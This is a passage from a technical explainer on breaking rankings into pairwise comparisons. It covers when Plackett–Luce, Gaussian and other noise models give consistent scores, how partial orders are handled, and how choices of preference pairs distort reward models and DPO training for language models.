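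The mismatch uses the probability that i beats j over all rankings, even when the analyst has kept only some pairs. This probability and its slope have simple formulas, which makes the minimization fast. For Gaussian noise, the slope is exp(−x²/4)/(2√π). Using the probability that i beats j in a kept pair would make the average mismatch zero at the true scores for any breaking, consistent or not, but that probability depends on the scores of all the other items and usually has no simple formula.

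In the earlier example with Plackett–Luce weights 4, 2 and 1, comparing only the top two positions gave fitted weights of 10, 6 and 5. The kept pairs contained enough information to find the true weights, but they were fitted with a formula meant for all pairs. The correct formula for these pairs is simple, which is rare. The odds of A against B are [W − w(B)]/[W − w(A)], where W is the total weight, so the reciprocals of the fitted weights are proportional to W − w for each item. Those reciprocals are in the proportion 3 : 5 : 6. For three items, the values of W − w add up to 2W, and 3 + 5 + 6 = 14, so W is 7 and the weights are 4, 2 and 1.

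### Flipped Gumbel noise

Gumbel noise has a long tail on the high side, so a rater occasionally sees an item as much better than it is. Flipped Gumbel noise is its mirror image, with the long tail on the low side. A rater with this noise in effect builds the ranking from the bottom, picking each item as the worst with probability proportional to exp(−θ), then picking the next worst from the remaining items in the same way, and so on.

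Flipping the Gumbel noise also flips the consistent breakings top to bottom. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that a breaking is consistent for flipped Gumbel noise if and only if, for each position, it compares the item there with every item *above* it or with none of them.

The two kinds of noise give the same probabilities for pairs. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws has a logistic distribution, which is symmetric, so flipping the sign of both draws leaves it unchanged. The Bradley–Terry formula is therefore right in both cases, and full breaking with a Bradley–Terry fit recovers the true scores. But comparing each winner with the rest recovers them only with Gumbel noise.

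Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, so the correct odds of A against B are 4 to 1, and C has the same score as B. With Gumbel noise, A comes first, second and third in 66.7%, 26.7% and 6.7% of rankings. The figures are 71.1%, 17.8% and 11.1% with flipped Gumbel noise, and 68.7%, 22.6% and 8.7% with Gaussian noise. The next table gives the odds of A against B that each breaking produces.

| Positions compared | Gumbel | Flipped Gumbel | Gaussian |
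|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 (full) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1–2, 1–3 (position-1) | 4 | 4.92 | 4.39 |
| 1–3, 2–3 | 7 | 4 | 5.24 |
| 1–2, 2–3 (adjacent) | 2.8 | 3.08 | 2.92 |
| 1–2 | 2.5 | 4 | 3.04 |
| 2–3 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.59 |
| 1–3 | 10 | 6.4 | 7.88 |

### Symmetric noise

In the Gaussian column, only full breaking gives the right odds. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove the same for all noise that can take any value and is symmetric around its mean, even if its shape differs between items. For rankings of nine items, 255 breakings are consistent under Plackett–Luce, compared with one under Gaussian noise.

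The proof for three positions starts by comparing the top and bottom. In the example, this comparison gives odds equal to the chance that A comes first divided by the chance that A comes last. The correct odds also include the rankings in which A comes second. A beats B in half of those, so including them adds the same amount to the numerator and denominator, which brings the ratio closer to 1. Comparing only the top and bottom therefore exaggerates A's advantage, whatever the noise.

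With three items, adjacent breaking is full breaking without the pair of first- and last-ranked items. Full breaking is consistent, but using that pair alone is not. As under Plackett–Luce, removing an inconsistent part from a consistent breaking leaves an inconsistent one, so adjacent breaking is also inconsistent.

Changing the sign of every score and every draw of noise turns the ranking upside down. So if a breaking is consistent for one noise distribution, the same breaking turned upside down is consistent for the mirror image of that distribution.

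For Gaussian noise, comparing only positions 1 and 2 is inconsistent, and so is comparing only positions 2 and 3. If either were consistent, the other would be consistent for flipped Gaussian noise. Flipping a Gaussian leaves it unchanged, so both would be consistent for the same model, and pooling them would give a consistent adjacent breaking. But we already know that adjacent breaking is inconsistent.

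Only two selections remain, position-1 breaking and its mirror image. Each is full breaking minus one of the single pairs we just ruled out, so both fail.

For longer rankings, the proof uses the same induction as for Plackett–Luce. The breaking must keep either all or none of the pairs among positions 2 to m, and likewise among positions 1 to m − 1. When m is at least 4, these two blocks share at least one pair, so the choice is the same for both. The only remaining pair is the top and bottom positions, and as before, a consistent breaking can't keep only that pair or drop only that pair.

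This argument uses symmetry only in the three-position case. Azari Soufiani and colleagues therefore prove a more general rule for noise that has the same shape for every item and can take any value. If full breaking is the only consistent breaking for three positions, it is the only one for any number. An analyst with an unusual noise distribution can use this rule to rule out every other breaking by finding one set of scores at which all six smaller breakings of three positions give wrong odds. The Gaussian column above does this for items with equal variance, so full breaking is the only consistent breaking for them in rankings of any length.

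The errors are sometimes small. In the example, the true gap between A and B under Gaussian noise is 1.19. Comparing winners with the rest and fitting the Gaussian formula gives 1.27, about 6% too high, while adjacent breaking gives 0.93, about 22% too low. Random error could easily hide a 6% bias in a few dozen rankings, but with many thousands the bias would be the main error.

### Keeping a single pair of positions

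The smallest possible breaking keeps one comparison per ranking. For noise that has the same shape for every item and can take any value, Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that at most one pair of positions is consistent, and that it must be either the top two or the bottom two.

Two positions that aren't neighbours are the top and bottom of the block that runs from one to the other, so that pair is inconsistent for the reason given above. A pair of neighbours in the middle of the ranking is the bottom pair of one block of three and the top pair of another. If such a pair were consistent, both the top pair and the bottom pair would be consistent for three items, and so would adjacent breaking, which is impossible. The same reasoning shows that the top pair and the bottom pair of a longer ranking can't both be consistent.

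The paper illustrates the three cases with Gaussian, Gumbel and flipped Gumbel noise, but it swaps the last two, assigning Plackett–Luce (Gumbel noise) to the case in which only the top two positions work. Under the paper's rule for Plackett–Luce, a breaking that compares the winner with the runner-up must also compare the winner with everyone else. The only pair that satisfies this rule by itself is the bottom two, since the second-to-last item has only one item below it. This matches the table, where positions 2 and 3 give the correct odds of 4 for Gumbel noise and positions 1 and 2 give 2.5. For flipped Gumbel noise, the top two positions work instead. This error in the example doesn't affect the theorems.

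The corrected version also fits a conjecture in the same paper that links the top-pair case to negative skewness and the bottom-pair case to positive skewness. Gumbel noise has positive skewness because its long tail is on the high side.

However, the conjecture can't mean that every skewed distribution has a consistent pair. If we add a very small amount of Gumbel noise to Gaussian noise, the sum is positively skewed, but the odds in the Gaussian column barely change. The bottom pair still gives about 2.6 instead of 4. At most, skewness determines which single pair could work, and an analyst would still have to check whether that pair does.

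### The 2014 experiment

Azari Soufiani and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated rankings of five items with Gaussian noise. They drew random positive true scores that added up to 1, and generated between 5 and 200 rankings. They compared full breaking, top-3 breaking and their own slower 2012 method for approximating maximum likelihood.

On the same data, the 2012 method took longer on average than either kind of breaking at every number of rankings tested. The average difference grew from about 17 seconds with 5 rankings to 1,021 seconds with 200. The average times for the two kinds of breaking never differed by more than about 0.04 seconds, so dropping pairs saved almost no time in these tests.

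Full breaking also ordered the items slightly better than the 2012 method, with a Kendall correlation 0.01 to 0.04 higher. This is surprising for the same reason as in the 2013 experiments, but the 2012 method relies on random draws and a limited number of rounds, so it may not have reached the maximum. The result is good evidence that full breaking is much faster and not noticeably worse, but weak evidence that it is more accurate.

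With 200 rankings, full breaking's Kendall correlation was 0.29 higher than top-3 breaking's. The paper attributes this gap to top-3 breaking being inconsistent for Gaussian noise. That explanation is doubtful because, under the 2013 definition, top-3 breaking of five items keeps nine of the ten pairs and drops only the pair of fourth- and fifth-ranked items.

The test's scores all lie between 0 and 1. If the noise has variance 1, as in the paper's formula, the items are close together compared with the noise. Dropping the last pair then mainly stretches all the estimated gaps by about 4.5%. Kendall correlation depends only on the order of the items, so a uniform stretch shouldn't lower it. The advantage also varied erratically, from 0.27 with 50 rankings to 0.08 with 100 and 0.34 with 150. The experiment probably exaggerates the harm from dropping a single pair, but the theorem doesn't depend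 on the experiment.

### Fitting Gaussian pairs by likelihood

Zhao and Xia extended the result for symmetric noise to likelihood fitting with multipliers. They prove that with Gaussian noise, the fit is consistent only if every pair of positions has the same multiplier. The unequal multipliers that keep the fit consistent under Plackett–Luce therefore make it inconsistent under Gaussian noise.

Multipliers make the proof harder, because the flipping argument no longer covers every case. Suppose an analyst counts the comparison between positions 1 and 2 twice, counts the one between 1 and 3 once, and drops the one between 2 and 3. The upside-down version counts the comparison between 2 and 3 twice and the one between 1 and 3 once. Adding the two versions gives full breaking with every pair counted twice, which is consistent, so the flipping argument produces no contradiction.

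This lopsided breaking is nearly right. In the example with correct odds of 4, it gives 3.83, and for items with almost equal scores its error practically disappears. To rule out such cases, Zhao and Xia add a condition on the tails. For at least one item, the slope of the logarithm of the noise density must fall steadily from left to right and grow without limit far out in the left tail. Gaussian noise meets this condition. Logistic and Laplace (two-sided exponential) noise don't, because their tails are too heavy. For those two, the 2014 theorem still rules out dropping pairs by position, but Zhao and Xia's theorem doesn't cover unequal multipliers.

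When all the items have the same noise distribution, Zhao and Xia allow a different multiplier for each pair of *items*, under the same conditions as for Plackett–Luce. An analyst can therefore still save computation by skipping the comparison of A with C in every ranking, or by dropping pairs at random, but can't drop pairs because of where the items ranked.

Zhao and Xia also prove that the likelihood of the pairs has a single peak for Gaussian noise if the comparisons link all the items. A standard hill-climbing optimizer will therefore find the scores that maximize the likelihood. Azari Soufiani and colleagues offer no such guarantee for their sum of squared mismatches.

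In Zhao and Xia's simulations, likelihood fitting on all pairs was faster and more accurate than the 2014 algorithm. The simulations used ten items with scores drawn between 0 and 5, Gaussian noise with variance 1, and 50,000 trials. One likely reason for the difference in accuracy is that the 2014 algorithm weights every mismatch equally, although some are much noisier than others. For Gaussian rankings, it is therefore better to keep all the pairs but replace the 2014 fitting procedure.

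### A logistic fit to Gaussian noise

Nobody knows the true shape of raters' noise, and developers use the logistic formula by default. Suppose they fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the pairs when the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. With two items, the fitted model reproduces the win rate exactly, but the gap between its two scores differs from the true gap.

| True gap | Win rate | Gap from the logistic fit | Ratio |
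|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 76.0% | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 92.1% | 2.46 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 98.3% | 4.06 | 1.35 |

The ratio grows with the gap, so the logistic fit stretches large gaps more than small ones, and more data doesn't remove this distortion. A constant ratio would be harmless because it would only change the units.

With three or more items, no set of logistic scores matches all the win rates. If the true scores are 0, 1 and 2, the higher-scored item wins 76.0% of comparisons between neighbours and 92.1% between the outer two. With unlimited complete rankings, the fitted scores are about 0, 1.19 and 2.38, which predict 76.7% and 91.5%. Each prediction is off by about 0.6 percentage points, an error that would be hard to detect without thousands of comparisons.

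Vojnović and Yun call it folklore that different models of pairs predict about equally well, and these numbers support that. They also warn that two models with similar predictions can differ greatly in how precisely the data determine the scores. When raters choose one item from a set, larger sets improve accuracy only slightly under Plackett–Luce but much more under some other noise distributions.

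The logistic fit with full breaking also converges to the right order, even though its formula is wrong for this noise. As Han and Xu showed, with complete rankings it matches each item's predicted average rank to its observed average rank, so it sorts the items by average rank. If every item has the same noise distribution, an item with a higher score has a better average rank, whatever the shape of the noise.

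### Order without a noise model

In *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026) try to recover only the order of the items, and work out how many rankings this takes. Their method splits each ranking into all its pairs but never fits a score model. It needs an upper limit V on the variance of the noise, and it assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every item and is log-concave. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density never curves upward, which is true of Gumbel, Gaussian, logistic, Laplace and uniform noise.

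The method depends on A beating B more than half the time exactly when A has the higher score. This is true for any noise distribution that the items share. Log-concavity is necessary to show how far above one half the win rate must be. If A's score is higher by at least ε, A's win rate is at least ½ + η/2, where η is the smaller of 2/3 and ε/√(6V).

After each ranking, the algorithm updates the observed win rate and a margin of error for every pair. It stops when all the margins are below η/4. It then places A above B whenever A's win rate against B exceeds ½ + η/4, and picks any order of the items consistent with these placements. With a probability the analyst sets in advance, this order misplaces only pairs whose scores differ by less than ε.

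The stopping rule needs at most about 7,500 rankings of ten items for a variance limit of 1, a tolerance of 0.5 and 95% confidence. This worst-case figure covers all log-concave noise, and a typical case with well-separated items would need fewer. The number grows roughly in proportion to V/ε², so halving the tolerance about quadruples it. Alovisetti and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, so an analyst who wants only the order loses little by breaking rankings into pairs.

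These guarantees are for repeated rankings of the same items. A reward model usually learns from slates that a rater ranked only once, so a developer can't apply the stopping rule to them directly.

If the noise is log-concave, like Gumbel or Gaussian noise, even an inconsistent breaking favours the better item in every pair, although it distorts the sizes of the gaps between scores. When A has a higher score than B, any ranking that places A above B is more probable than the same ranking with the two swapped, so A wins most of its comparisons with B whichever positions the analyst keeps. In the table of odds for the three kinds of noise, every entry is above 1, but many are far from 4.

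The order is enough to choose the best of several responses, but a developer who trains a language model on the size of the reward also needs to know how much better one response is than another. An 80% win rate means a reward gap of 1.39 under the Bradley–Terry model and 1.19 under Gaussian noise of variance 1, and a win rate alone can't determine which gap is right.

Whole rankings contain some of the missing information. In the example above, Gumbel and flipped Gumbel noise give identical win rates for every pair, but A comes second in 26.7% of rankings with one and 17.8% with the other. An analyst who keeps the rankings intact can use this difference to choose between the two models.

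## What happens when raters give only part of a ranking?

When raters give only part of a ranking, an analyst who keeps every pair can still end up with wrong scores. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the pairs have the right odds if raters name the best item or the best few in order, but the wrong odds if they name the worst item or pick out the best few without ordering them.

An incomplete answer of this kind is a partial order, meaning a set of comparisons that don't contradict each other but leave some pairs unordered. A rater who picks the best of nine responses ranks it above each of the other eight, but doesn't order those eight among themselves. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) shows that ranking the top t of m items in order yields t(2m − t − 1)/2 pairs. The top two of nine therefore yield 15 of the 36 pairs.

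Star ratings also produce partial orders, because several items can get the same number of stars. Khetan and Oh treat such a tie as missing information, assuming that the rater perceived a difference but didn't report it. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018), which describes a software package for fitting Plackett–Luce models, instead extends the model so that a tie can be a real outcome. The results below are about ties treated as missing information.

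### Naming the best or the worst

In the earlier example, with weights 4, 2 and 1, if raters name only the best item, the implied pairs are the same as in position-1 breaking, so all three odds are right.

If raters name only the worst item, then in every 105 answers A is named 11 times, B 30 times and C 64 times. Each answer implies that the other two items beat the one named, so A beats B 30 times and loses to B 11 times. The next table compares the two questions under Gumbel noise and under its mirror image, flipped Gumbel noise.

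| Noise and question | A against B | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| *True ratio of weights* | *2* | *4* | *2* |
| Gumbel, best only | 60/30 = 2 | 60/15 = 4 | 30/15 = 2 |
| Gumbel, worst only | 30/11 ≈ 2.73 | 64/11 ≈ 5.82 | 64/30 ≈ 2.13 |
| Flipped Gumbel, best only | 64/30 ≈ 2.13 | 64/11 ≈ 5.82 | 30/11 ≈ 2.73 |
| Flipped Gumbel, worst only | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The asymmetry between asking for the best and asking for the worst therefore comes from the Gumbel noise, and it reverses when the noise is flipped. With Gaussian noise, neither question gives the right odds.

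The worst-only error is hard to notice because a Bradley–Terry model with weights 1/11, 1/30 and 1/64 reproduces all three wrong odds exactly. The fit is exact whenever raters name only the worst item of one fixed slate, because each item's fitted weight is then proportional to one divided by its chance of coming last. The items are still in the right order, but the fitted gap between A and B is 1.00 instead of 0.69.

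Asking raters to pick their two favourites of three items, without ordering them, yields the same pairs as asking them to pick the worst, so it produces the same errors.

Best-only answers are common because customers give one whenever they buy from a set of products. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) uses these answers in algorithms that learn which products a seller should offer. The algorithms split each choice into pairs and estimate how often one product beats another. The paper shows that if customers have chosen one of two products at least v times when both were on offer, the chance that the estimated win rate is too high by η or more is at most exp(−2vη²). After 1,000 such choices, the chance of an overestimate of five percentage points or more is below 0.7%.

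### Separators

Khetan and Oh worked out which pairs an analyst can safely take from any partial order. Their method is to find separators. An item is a separator if the rater's answer places every other item above or below it, with at least one below.

Suppose a rater reports that U beats V and X, V beats W, W and X both beat Y, and Y beats Z. These statements imply 13 of the 15 possible pairs, all except X against V and X against W. U is a separator because every other item is below it. Y is also a separator because it has four items above it and one below. Z is not a separator because it has nothing below it.

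Each separator has its own graph, which joins the separator to every item below it. Here the analyst keeps U's five wins and Y's win over Z, and drops the other seven pairs. Each graph is a position-k breaking of the complete ranking the rater had in mind, with U in position 1 and Y in position 5. The analyst must drop "V beats Y", even though the rater reported it, because V's exact position is unknown and the rater didn't compare V with every item below it.

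The analyst then fits Bradley–Terry probabilities to the kept pairs, by choosing the scores that maximize the sum, over all raters and all their separators s, of

λ(s) × [the sum of ln p(s,i) over all items i below s].

Here p(s,i) is the probability that s beats i under the candidate scores, and λ(s) is a multiplier shared by all pairs in one graph. The multipliers can differ between graphs, so Khetan and Oh choose them for accuracy.

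A separator with 100 items below it yields 100 pairs, but they all come from one choice. If every pair counts equally, that choice has 100 times the influence of a choice between two items. Khetan and Oh therefore set λ(s) to 1/(m − k) for a separator in position k of m items, so that the multipliers of each graph add up to 1. They call this value optimal, but it (almost exactly) minimizes their upper bound on the error, which may differ from the error itself.

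In one simulation, 1,024 raters listed their top 8 of 128 items, and about 82,000 others chose the best item from a set whose size varied. When that set had two items, counting all pairs equally gave a mean squared error about ten times as large as using the recommended multipliers, because pairs from the top-8 lists dominated the estimate.

Worst-only answers contain no separators, because the last item has nothing below it and the rater hasn't said which item came second to last. The method therefore doesn't use these answers, and it is consistent for them only in that sense.

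### Cost and accuracy

The direct way to compute the likelihood of a partial order is to add up the probabilities of all the complete rankings that fit it. Suppose raters report which item came 12th out of 20, and which items came above and below it. The 11 items above could be in any of 11! orders, so each answer requires a sum of almost 40 million terms, while the separator method needs eight pairs.

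Khetan and Oh also bound the error of the estimates. If there are d items in total and the raters' answers contain L separators, the root-mean-square error of the scores is at most

[C / (αγ)] × √(d ln d / L),

with probability at least 1 − 3e³/d³, provided L is large enough. Four times as many separators therefore halve the bound. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the slates connect the items. It equals 1 if raters compare all pairs of items equally often, and falls towards 0 if the slates form a long chain in which neighbours share only one item. The number γ also lies between 0 and 1, and shrinks as the lowest separator gets closer to the bottom of the ranking.

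The constant C is 4√2 × e^(4b) × (1 + e^(2b))², where all the true scores lie between −b and b. In the paper's main simulations b is 2, which makes C about 52 million. The bound is therefore useful for understanding how the error changes with more data, but it gives almost no information about how large the error is.

The simulations support the predicted rate. With 1,024 items and slates of 128, the mean squared error fell in proportion to the number of separators. Separators at random positions worked better than the same number at the top, which gave poor estimates for weak items. Separators at the bottom were much worse. When raters ranked only their worst eight items, about 200 of the strongest items never appeared in a pair, and only the weakest 400 or so had good estimates.

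Another simulation compared the separator method with the same number of pairs drawn at random from the raters' answers. The separator method's error kept falling as the number of raters grew, while the error from random pairs levelled off, though random pairs had a lower error when there were few raters.

On real rankings of sushi, jokes and election candidates, the separator method came closer to the reference scores than the 2013 algorithm. The reference scores were maximum likelihood estimates from the complete data, which may have favoured the separator method because it also fits by likelihood. The separator method was slightly worse at predicting the sushi raters' own rankings. Using only the top five choices of 5,000 people, its average correlation with their rankings was 0.200, compared with 0.217 for the 2013 algorithm.

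Dropping pairs also reduces accuracy. When raters report a single position k, Khetan and Oh's bound on the squared error is about k times the lowest squared error that any unbiased method could achieve, ignoring logarithmic factors. This factor is an upper limit, so the actual loss may be smaller.

### Comparing groups of items

Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank*, recover some of the lost information by dividing each answer into groups that the rater placed in a clear order, then comparing each group with everything below it.

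With the worst-only question, the upper group is {A, B} and the lower group is C. The probability that both A and B beat C is the sum of the probabilities of the two rankings that put C last, 40/105 + 24/105 = 64/105. Fitting scores to this probability uses the rater's answer correctly, but splitting the answer into "A beats C" and "B beats C" doesn't.

A group of g items has g! possible orders, so the analyst sets a limit M and ignores groups with more than M items. With M = 1, only separators remain. A higher limit uses more of the data but takes more computation. Suppose each rater's groups, from the top, contain 1 item, then 2, then 3, and so on. Raising M from 1 to 5 increases the number of items in usable groups from 1 to 15 per rater, which should cut the error to roughly a quarter, but the computation grows in proportion to M!, a factor of 120.

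Khetan and Oh prove that every local maximum of the fit is a global one and that the fit is consistent when every rater sees all the items. It is consistent because a Plackett–Luce ranking is memoryless, so the probability of the whole sequence of groups is the product of the separate group probabilities. If M is large enough to include every group, the method is maximum likelihood for the grouped answer, and treating the groups as independent loses no information. Any remaining loss comes from statements that the grouping can't express, such as V beating W in the earlier example.

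In simulations with 256 items and slates of 32, each increase in M reduced the error, while the error from using all the implied pairs stopped falling. In a test on real rankings of sushi, Khetan and Oh hid the order within each person's top few choices and within the rest. The method did as well as an analyst who knew the order of the top group when that group held up to six of the ten items.

The factorial cost is avoidable. In terms of exponential waiting times, the upper group wins if all its events occur before the first event in the lower group. If W is the total weight of the lower group, this has probability

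∫ W exp(−Wt) × [the product of 1 − exp(−wt) over all weights w in the upper group] dt,

with t running from 0 to infinity. For A and B against C, the integral is 1 − 1/5 − 1/3 + 1/7, which is again 64/105. A computer can evaluate a single integral like this numerically even for large groups. That weakens the case for a low M, and for the separator method, when the answers consist of ordered groups. More tangled partial orders can still require long sums.

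### How a theorem came to be misquoted

Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved that full breaking, which uses all the pairs, is consistent for complete rankings, the kind of data that both their 2013 and 2014 papers start from. Several papers nevertheless cite them for the claim that using all the pairs leads to wrong scores.

In their first paper, Khetan and Oh write that the full breaking estimator "is inconsistent" and cite the 2014 theorem. They are right about the raters they are discussing, who report only a single position, but the theorem supports the claim only after an extra step. The pairs in a partial answer are only some of the pairs in the complete ranking behind it. For example, keeping every pair from a worst-only answer amounts to keeping only the complete ranking's pairs that involve the bottom position, and the theorem shows that this breaking is inconsistent. In the same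 passage, Khetan and Oh note that full breaking achieves the best possible error rate for traditional data, which include complete rankings.

Two later papers leave out that qualification. In the paper on groups, Khetan and Oh write that Azari Soufiani and colleagues showed that including all paired comparisons can make the estimate inconsistent, but they don't add that this requires incomplete answers. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso, 2017) goes further and describes the 2014 paper as a study of the bias from replacing full rankings with "the set of all pairwise comparisons", which is the one case that is consistent for every noise distribution in that paper. It doesn't cite Khetan and Oh, so the misreading probably arose independently.

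The terms are easy to confuse because "full" can describe either the ranking or the breaking, and "partial ranking" has two meanings. In *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014), Hajek, Oh and Xu use "partial ranking" to mean a complete ranking of some of the items. They prove that when each rater ranks every item in a randomly chosen set, full breaking comes within a logarithmic factor of the lowest possible error. Sewoong Oh also co-wrote a paper in which full breaking fails for partial orders, and both results are correct.

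Negahban, Oh and colleagues (2017) write in *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* that breaking "can be inconsistent" for partial rankings unless it uses special multipliers, but that ordinary breaking works when each rater ranks a slate completely. For complete rankings, they also prove an error bound in a model that gives each rater separate but related scores. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the slate size, as is their bound for fitting the whole rankings.

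The paper on groups contains a similar overstatement about other kinds of noise. It says that the method extends to flipped Gumbel noise, but that "for general RUMs there is no consistent rank-breaking" (RUMs are random utility models). This is wrong for complete rankings, because full breaking is consistent whenever the analyst knows the shape of the noise. The statement does hold for the incomplete answers that Khetan and Oh study, since full breaking is the only consistent method with Gaussian noise, and so none exists for an answer that always leaves the same positions unordered.

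### When the gaps depend on the preferences

Khetan and Oh assume that the pattern of each answer is fixed in advance. For example, the analyst might ask for the best item and then the next three as a group, and the rater only chooses which items go in those positions. Khetan and Oh leave patterns that depend on the rater's preferences to future work.

This excludes star ratings, one of the paper's own motivating examples, because the number of items in each group depends on how much the rater likes them. Suppose raters give a thumbs-up to every item whose perceived value is above a fixed bar, and B gets one 50% of the time. With Gumbel noise and weights of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, A then gets one 75% of the time and C 29%. When a rater approves exactly one item, the response looks just like a best-of-three answer. But among those responses, A is approved three times as often as B and about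 seven times as often as C, rather than the two and four times expected from best-of-three answers. The separator method would therefore converge to the wrong scores.

Gaps in a ranking can sometimes depend on the rater's preferences without making the scores wrong. A rater who works down from the top can decide whether to continue based on the items already listed, because the odds at each separator are right whatever items rank above it. If raters in the example rank the last two items only when A came first, the odds for the three pairs are still 2, 4 and 2. The scores go wrong when the decision depends on the items still to come, for instance if raters stop because the rest all seem equally bad.

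Gaps can also make a good item look terrible. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues give the example of an item that appears in the data only when it comes last. To exclude such cases, they assume that the positions that go missing don't depend on which items hold them. Even under this assumption, the scores are badly wrong when the data contain only the top two items of each ranking.

They prove that an analyst can still recover the order of the items from one pair per Plackett–Luce ranking by counting how many opponents each item beats more than half the time. In their test on sushi rankings, choosing the two positions at random gave better estimates than using the same two every time. The choice of pairs must not depend on the results, though, because filtering pairs after seeing which item won makes the gaps depend on the preferences again.

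## What do common ways of making preference pairs do to a reward model?

Training on every pair from each ranking steers a reward model towards the true reward, even though a rater usually ranks each slate only once. Comparing the best response with a randomly chosen other response also works if the noise is Gumbel. Two other popular methods, comparing the best response with the worst and comparing responses ranked next to each other, steer the model towards a different reward that depends on the other responses in the slate. Several experiments have nevertheless produced better language models from high-contrast pairs, probably for reasons mostly unrelated to how accurate the scores are.

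### The expected loss on one slate

The theorems so far mostly describe a few items that many people rank. In a reward model's data, most responses appear in only one slate, so nobody can count how often one response beats another. But the same network scores every response, which links the slates.

Let r(i) be the network's score for response i and r*(i) its true reward. For a given slate, let q(i,j) be the probability that the rater places i above j and the developer keeps that pair. The expected Bradley–Terry loss on the slate is the sum, over all pairs of responses i and j, of

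−q(i,j) ln σ(r(i) − r(j)) − q(j,i) ln σ(r(j) − r(i)),

where σ is the logistic function.

Response i wins a share q(i,j)/[q(i,j) + q(j,i)] of the kept comparisons with j. The pair's part of the loss is lowest when the network's predicted probability that i beats j equals this share. Each pair therefore pulls the gap between i's and j's scores towards the logarithm of the odds q(i,j)/q(j,i). How often the developer keeps the pair affects only the pair's weight in the loss.

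If the developer keeps all the pairs, then under Plackett–Luce the share of rankings that place i above j is σ(r*(i) − r*(j)), whatever else is in the slate. The true reward r* therefore minimizes the expected loss on every pair in every slate, so it also minimizes the average over slates, however the developer chose the prompts and sampled the responses. This means that many different slates, each ranked once, can replace many rankings of the same slate. If chains of comparisons link all the responses to each prompt, the solution is unique up to a constant for each prompt. These constants are undetermined because raters never compare responses to different prompts.

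If the developer keeps only some of the pairs from each ranking, the odds that one response beats another usually depend on the other responses in the slate. Under Plackett–Luce, only unions of position-k breakings give the right odds in every slate.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves a version of this result for a simplified reward model. Only the last layer of the network is trained, so the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. One rater ranks each of n slates, and the developer splits every ranking into all its pairs. The error in the fitted reward then shrinks at least as fast as √(d/n), up to constants, so four times as many slates halve the bound. The bound covers only features in which the compared responses differ. If all the responses in every slate are equally polite, for example,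 nobody can learn from the data how much raters value politeness.

A reward model that converges to the right reward doesn't guarantee good choices either. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which picking the response with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. This happens because a response that raters rarely see can get a high score by luck. They propose lowering the scores of responses that the data cover poorly, and point out that a penalty for straying from the original language model has a similar effect.

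### Best against worst

If a developer keeps only the best and worst response in each ranking, the odds in the running example (weights 4, 2 and 1) rise from 2 to 10/3 for A against B, from 4 to 8 for A against C, and from 2 to 2.4 for B against C.

These odds follow a simple pattern. To put A first and C last, the rater picks A from all three, with probability w(A)/W, and then picks B over C, with probability w(B)/[W − w(A)], where W is the total weight. The reverse ranking has probability w(C)/W × w(B)/[W − w(C)]. In the ratio of the two, W and w(B) cancel, leaving

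{w(A)/[W − w(A)]} / {w(C)/[W − w(C)]}.

A Bradley–Terry model therefore fits all three odds exactly if it gives each response the weight w/(W − w), which is the odds that the response comes first in the slate. These weights are 4/3 for A, 2/5 for B and 1/6 for C. As with the earlier perfect fits, testing on held-out pairs of the same kind won't reveal the error.

The fitted scores keep the correct order because w/(W − w) rises with w, but the gaps between them are wrong. The true score gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 0.69, but the fitted gaps are 1.20 and 0.88.

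The gaps matter once a developer trains a language model on the reward. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which makes it costly for the model to move away from a reference model (normally the model before this stage of training). Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the best trade-off. The trained model should produce response y with probability proportional to

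π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the reference model's probability of producing y, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the reference model produces A, B and C equally often and β is 1, the two rewards give the following results.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score (C = 0) | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Score from best against worst | 2.08 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Model's output with the true reward | 57% | 29% | 14% |
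| Model's output with the fitted reward | 70% | 21% | 9% |

Developers can easily undo part of this error by raising β. Pairing best against worst stretches the gap between A and C by a factor of 1.5, and multiplying all the scores by 1.5 has the same effect as dividing β by 1.5. Raising β from 1 to 1.5 gives 59%, 26% and 15%, which is close to the correct output. Developers often tune β by trial and error, so they may correct much of the stretch without knowing it.

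The distortion matters more when the better response is rare under the reference model. The trained model prefers A to B only if A's advantage in reward outweighs B's advantage in probability. With β at 0.1, the true gap of 0.69 is large enough for the model to prefer A until the reference model produces B about 1,000 times as often as A. The fitted gap of 1.20 raises that limit to about 170,000 times. A model trained on the fitted reward will therefore sometimes prefer an unusual response that it would not prefer if trained on the true reward.

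All of this also applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Han and colleagues explain that DPO uses β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] as an implicit reward in the same Bradley–Terry loss, where π(y) is the trained model's probability of producing y. A bias in the pairs therefore biases the language model directly.

### When slates vary

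With a single slate of three items, the wrong scores are at least a fixed function of the right ones. In real data, the other items in the slate vary, and they distort the same comparison by different amounts.

Suppose A and C also appear in a slate with a very strong response, D, of weight 20. If we pair only the best response with the worst, the odds of A beating C are about 4.6, compared with 8 when B was the third response. A reward model gives A and C one score each, so it cannot match both odds, and training produces a compromise that depends on how often each kind of slate occurs. Two developers whose raters have identical preferences would therefore end up with reward models that give different scores if one sampled stronger competing responses than the other.

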